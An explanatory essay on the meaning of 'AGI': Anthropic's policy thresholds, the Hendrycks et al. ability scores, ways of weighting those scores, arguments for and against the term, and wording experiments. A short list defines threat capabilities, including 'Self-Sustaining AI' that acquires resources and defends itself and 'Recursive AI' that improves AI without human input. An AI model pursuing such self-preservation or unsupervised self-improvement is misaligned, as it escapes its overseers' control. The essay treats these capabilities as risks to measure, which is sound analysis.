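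Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for the acceleration of AI research. In the filing that Future of Life Institute quotes, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This threshold is narrower than AGI, and people can collect evidence about it, as METR did, but applying it still requires judgement. If research is going twice as fast, somebody must decide whether that is dramatic, and how much of the increase is due to AI rather than to more staff or computing power.

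In November 2026 Anthropic added a rule that for the first 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use the model for research aimed at making future AI more capable. The rule can apply repeatedly because an advance over earlier models triggers it, whereas a rule about reaching AGI would presumably apply once. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the delay hopelessly short. He supposes that once self-improvement takes off, it might take six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level, so the waiting periods would total 84 days at most.

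Companies can also change their thresholds. The Future of Life Institute accuses Anthropic of weakening its policy earlier in 2026 by abandoning promises to pause unsafe development and removing important triggers related to RSI. If that is accurate, the company loosened its rules just as the risk they covered was becoming more pressing, and it did not need an ambiguous definition of AGI to do so.

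## Would a fixed definition or a different word communicate better?

A fixed definition of AGI works well among people who agree to use it, such as forecasters, but nobody can make companies or the public adopt one. Replacing the term with "superintelligence" would probably lead to the same problem, because the meaning of that word has begun to drift too. Naming the intended ability or event is usually clearer. Experiments show that the choice of term can change how people see a computer system, but none appears to have tested "AGI".

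### What "AGI will arrive by 2028" predicts

The sentence "AGI will arrive by 2028" sounds like a forecast, but its content depends almost entirely on the definition.

| Definition of AGI | What the sentence predicts | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth, as in Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 essay | Nothing new | They think AGI is already here |
| The cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult | A model that reasons, sees, hears and remembers about as well as such a person | Psychological tests adapted for AI |
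| OpenAI's Charter | Highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | Comparisons with workers across the economy |
| The stricter half of the US commission's 2024 definition | A system that beats the sharpest human minds at every task | One task at which a person still wins would refute it |

Suppose two advisers to a labour ministry both agree with the sentence. Anna is thinking of a well-educated adult's abilities, so she expects an office assistant that remembers last month's meetings and rarely makes things up. Ben is thinking of the Charter, so he expects machines that do most jobs better than people. Anna recommends training courses, while Ben wants a plan for mass unemployment. If Anna's assistant arrives in 2028 but still can't do most jobs, Anna will think the forecast was right and Ben will think it was wrong. A third adviser, Carla, might reject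 the sentence because she thinks AGI must beat the best humans at everything, yet expect the same events as Anna.

Experts' forecasts also depend heavily on wording. In October 2023, a survey asked 2,778 AI researchers about full automation in two ways. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* notes that their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every *task* by 2047. For every *occupation*, the 50% date was 2116. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the 69-year gap seems to come mostly from the wording.

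### Fixing the definition

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed attempts to give the term a testable meaning. It defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus, who has repeatedly disputed claims that AGI is here, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, so the definition comes from more than one side of the argument.

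Hendrycks and colleagues based their method on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities drawn from about a century of test results. Psychologists developed it by grouping tests whose scores tend to rise and fall together from person to person. The method uses the theory to choose ten broad abilities, makes each one worth 10% of the total, and defines AGI as a score of 100%.

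| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind an unfamiliar puzzle | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
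| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way out of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk or repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text or react to a signal quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability is worth ten points, which are divided among narrower skills. In reasoning, for example, induction (working out a rule from specific cases) is worth four points. Deduction and understanding what other people know are worth two each, and planning and adapting to feedback are worth one each. GPT-5 lost two points on induction and one on adapting to feedback.

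People grade the tasks by hand and can use the best tests available at the time, so a company can't reach 100% just by training a model on one fixed set of questions. However, two graders may arrive at different totals.

The published scores are old. In August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues set up for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models score higher on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 150, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Epoch's November newsletter. Nobody can convert these index values into scores under the definition, but today's best models would very probably score above 57%.

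This definition makes "AGI by 2028" a forecast that can be proved wrong. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the paper, gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) explain that only long-term memory storage seemed to need a breakthrough, roughly on the scale of the first reasoning models, and that they expected ordinary engineering to fill the other gaps. In a later note on the article, Khoja wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in the forecast.

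### How should the scores be combined?

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights are not neutral because they imply that every ability matters equally. A slow system can still learn and reason, but one that retains nothing between sessions can't build on experience. Reynolds would weight each ability mainly by how closely it is linked to general intelligence in humans. In an illustrative set, reasoning counts for 14%, knowledge and mathematics for 13% each, and speed for 6%.

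Oddly, that set of weights gives long-term memory storage only 7%, although its absence is Reynolds's main example of what equal weights get wrong. With the scores above, these weights would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to about 64%. Reynolds calls them a starting point, however, and recommends publishing both totals.

Any weighted average lets strength in one area make up for complete failure in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, therefore uses a different kind of average:

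$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here *s* is the system's score on each ability. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. At *p* = 0, where the formula doesn't work, Fourati uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. The final score averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. A model that scores 50% on all ten abilities gets 50%, but one that scores 100% on five and zero on the others gets far less, even though their ordinary averages are the same.

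This method cuts GPT-4's total from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. (The current version of the paper gives GPT-5 57%, not the 58% Fourati starts from.) But the result depends partly on the value that replaces zeros. A true zero on any ability would make the total zero whenever *p* is zero or less, so Fourati uses one in a million instead. At *p* = 0, that gives GPT-5 16%, whereas one in ten thousand would give about 25%. Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, but percentages on two different scales can be close by chance.

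GPT-5 can therefore score 24%, 57% or 64% on nearly the same test results. A system with full marks on everything would score 100% under all three methods, so the choice of method affects how close a model seems to AGI but not what counts as AGI. The choice matters more if people treat 95% as close enough. A model with that score could have lost all five points on long-term memory storage, which would mean it lacked half of that ability. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can hide such failures and recommend publishing the ten separate scores as well.

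### Human tests for machines

A psychologist can usually assume that a person sees a picture puzzle properly, but can't safely assume this about a model. Khoja and Hiscott report that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they received the puzzles as text. A model's low reasoning score may therefore reflect poor vision. The theory also groups abilities that are correlated in people but may not be in machines.

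David Rein, of the evaluation group METR, told Science News that even excellent results on bar or medical exams do little to guarantee expert performance in messy, real-world conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues note that their own examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral.

Even this detailed definition leaves room for argument about whether a particular product qualifies. Reynolds worries that a model tested only once might be relying on material still in its context window, and could lose the ability the next day. Reynolds would teach it something, close the session, and test it later without its old notes. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly regard long context windows as a workaround for missing memory. Greg Brockman took a different view of GPT-6 Astra, calling it a detail whether a model's memory was in its weights or its notes. *Definitional alignment before capability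 alignment* points out that the definition also leaves unclear whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it.

A fixed definition also has no effect on people who ignore it. When Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" eleven months after the paper came out, he cited no definition.

### Keeping the word or dropping it

The case for keeping the word is that its vagueness often does no harm. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares AGI to the Bay Area as the destination of a long drive, where the vagueness causes trouble only once the driver gets close. A driver leaving Chicago, for example, can set off without knowing whether the address is in San Francisco or San Jose, because most of the route is the same.

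In a 2026 essay, Helen Toner, of the research centre CSET, uses a similar image to argue for dropping the word, calling AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When researchers adopted the term in the early 2000s, all of these ideas were far from being achieved, so the word usefully distinguished them from programs that could only filter spam or read postcodes. Models have since become excellent at some things and stayed poor at others, so they now meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others. If AI had improved evenly, systems might have met the various definitions at about the same time.

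Toner thinks the term "AGI" stopped being useful as early as 2022, because ChatGPT was clearly general but below human level in most ways. She jokes that people responded by coining "general-purpose artificial intelligence", though EU negotiators were already using nearly the same term in 2021.

Irving's and Toner's comparisons both imply that a vague word is harmless while AGI is far off, so the case for keeping the word depends on how close AGI is. By late 2026 Toner's argument is stronger, since the leading models arguably meet the British government's definition but not the US commission's. "AGI" still works as the name of a research field, where nobody has to decide whether a particular product qualifies. Toner also accepts it in the slang term "AGI-pilled", because the vagueness is useful there.

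Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to AGI as a goal, not just as a word. They argue that talk of AGI worsens six problems:

- People think they share a goal when they don't.
- Vague concepts lead to experiments that can't prove anybody wrong.
- Researchers present political and ethical choices as technical ones.
- Incentives or luck decide which goals they pursue.
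- The promise of generality lets them put off decisions about what a system is for.
- Other disciplines, and the people AI affects, have little say.

Calling a system "general" can let people avoid specifying what it must do. A hospital that buys a "general" assistant, for example, may never decide which tasks the assistant must do safely, or how to test them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue many specific goals instead of one, and to involve more people in choosing them.

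They also consider the objection that a better definition of AGI would be enough. They answer that people like AGI as a goal because they expect it to unite the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word's associations would encourage hype however carefully researchers defined it. The point about hype is persuasive for public announcements, and Astra's launch supports it. Their wider argument is weaker. They acknowledge that the six problems exist without AGI, and researchers would presumably still chase benchmark scores if nobody used the word. They also accept that a better account of AGI might reduce some of the problems.

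### Would another word last longer?

Toner suggests "superintelligence" as the simplest single term for AI far beyond today's. She admits that the term is just as fuzzy as "AGI", but thinks superintelligence is still far enough away for the word to point in a useful direction. If so, the word should stop being useful as systems get closer, just as "AGI" did. That may happen sooner, since a commenter on her essay already saw misleading definitions of superintelligence, and President Trump's order of September 2026 applied "super intelligence" to everything the government had called AI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that people also disagree about the meaning of "human-level AI".

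"Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Because the term refers to an effect on the world, a product can't meet the definition on launch day. But this also makes the term a poor trigger for precautions, since people can confirm the change only once it is under way. The timing also depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI. The change could be difficult to measure too. Toner's understanding is that some of the people who have thought most about this expect huge transformations that may not show up in economic figures. And "transformative" is an everyday word of praise, so companies could easily apply it to minor product features.

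Naming a specific capability works better. Hendrycks and colleagues define several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI:

- **Pandemic AI** can engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic.
- **Cyberwarfare AI** can plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Self-Sustaining AI** can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend itself.
- **Recursive AI** can do all the research needed to create markedly better AI, without human input.
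- **Replacement AI** does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones.

Toner likewise asks people who predict a turning point to name the milestone they expect to cause it and to explain why. Her examples include fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion, and AI as adaptable as humans, which could cause massive and permanent job losses. Another is conscious AI, which would be even harder to verify than AGI.

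The advisers at the labour ministry would have noticed that they disagreed if they had named specific capabilities instead of using the term AGI. Anna would have written that by the end of 2028 an AI assistant will remember what it learned a month earlier. Ben would have written that AI will be able to do most jobs better than the people who hold them.

The meanings of capability names can also drift. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and a company might describe that as automated AI research. But the definition of Recursive AI covers the whole research process and allows no human input, so a critic could refute the claim by pointing to work that people still do. With AGI, the critic would first have to argue about which definition applies.

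Plain descriptions have limits too. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports a survey about "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. Those phrases are easier to understand than AGI, but people may still disagree about which experts and which tasks they mean. Toner quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra's warning that people interpret phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" very differently. For readers who expect radical change, Toner therefore recommends vivid events, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year. Such events are hard to misunderstand, but they are too extreme to help much with near-term decisions such as next year's training budget.

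### Experiments on wording

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, ran two online experiments on names for software that makes decisions or helps people make them. In one, 397 participants each saw one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "robot" or "artificial intelligence", with no description of the system. People rated "artificial intelligence" as more complex than a "computer" or an "automated system", and as more human-like than most of the other terms. The choice of term accounted for 18% of the variation in how capable people thought the technology was, and 44% of the variation in how familiar it seemed.

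The participants also compared the technology with humans on thirteen tasks, including predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness. The choice of term made no significant difference to these comparisons.

In the other experiment, 622 people read about a manager or a computer system that either assigned maintenance jobs in a factory or evaluated a call-centre employee. Langer and colleagues gave the system one of six names. Overall, people trusted an "algorithm" more than "artificial intelligence" and thought its decisions were fairer. But the effect of a name could depend on the task: a "sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of all the systems for evaluating staff and the worst for assigning work. The names had no significant effect on a longer set of questions about whether the procedure was just.

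Neither experiment tested the term "AGI". The comparison with humans is the most relevant result, and it suggests that a grander name might change how much people trust a system without changing what they think it can do. This evidence is weak, though. Langer and colleagues suspect that participants may have lumped every term together as "not a human", which would have hidden any effect. Unlike "algorithm", "AGI" also implies something about a system's ability, and the experiments took place before ChatGPT.

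Other researchers have varied the definition or the topic. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which 250 people each read one of five definitions of AI, all about finding patterns in data. GovAI tested what Americans count as AI, automation, machine learning and robotics. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on different topics, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Because their tests compared topics, they don't show whether "AGI" is a good name for any of them.

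An experiment could test how well "AGI" communicates. One group would read "AGI will arrive by the end of 2028", another would read the same sentence with the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, and a third would read a plain description of the same abilities without the term. Everyone would say which events they expected by that date, such as an assistant that remembers last month's meetings or a machine that can do their own job. The best wording would be the one whose readers' expectations most often matched what the writer meant.
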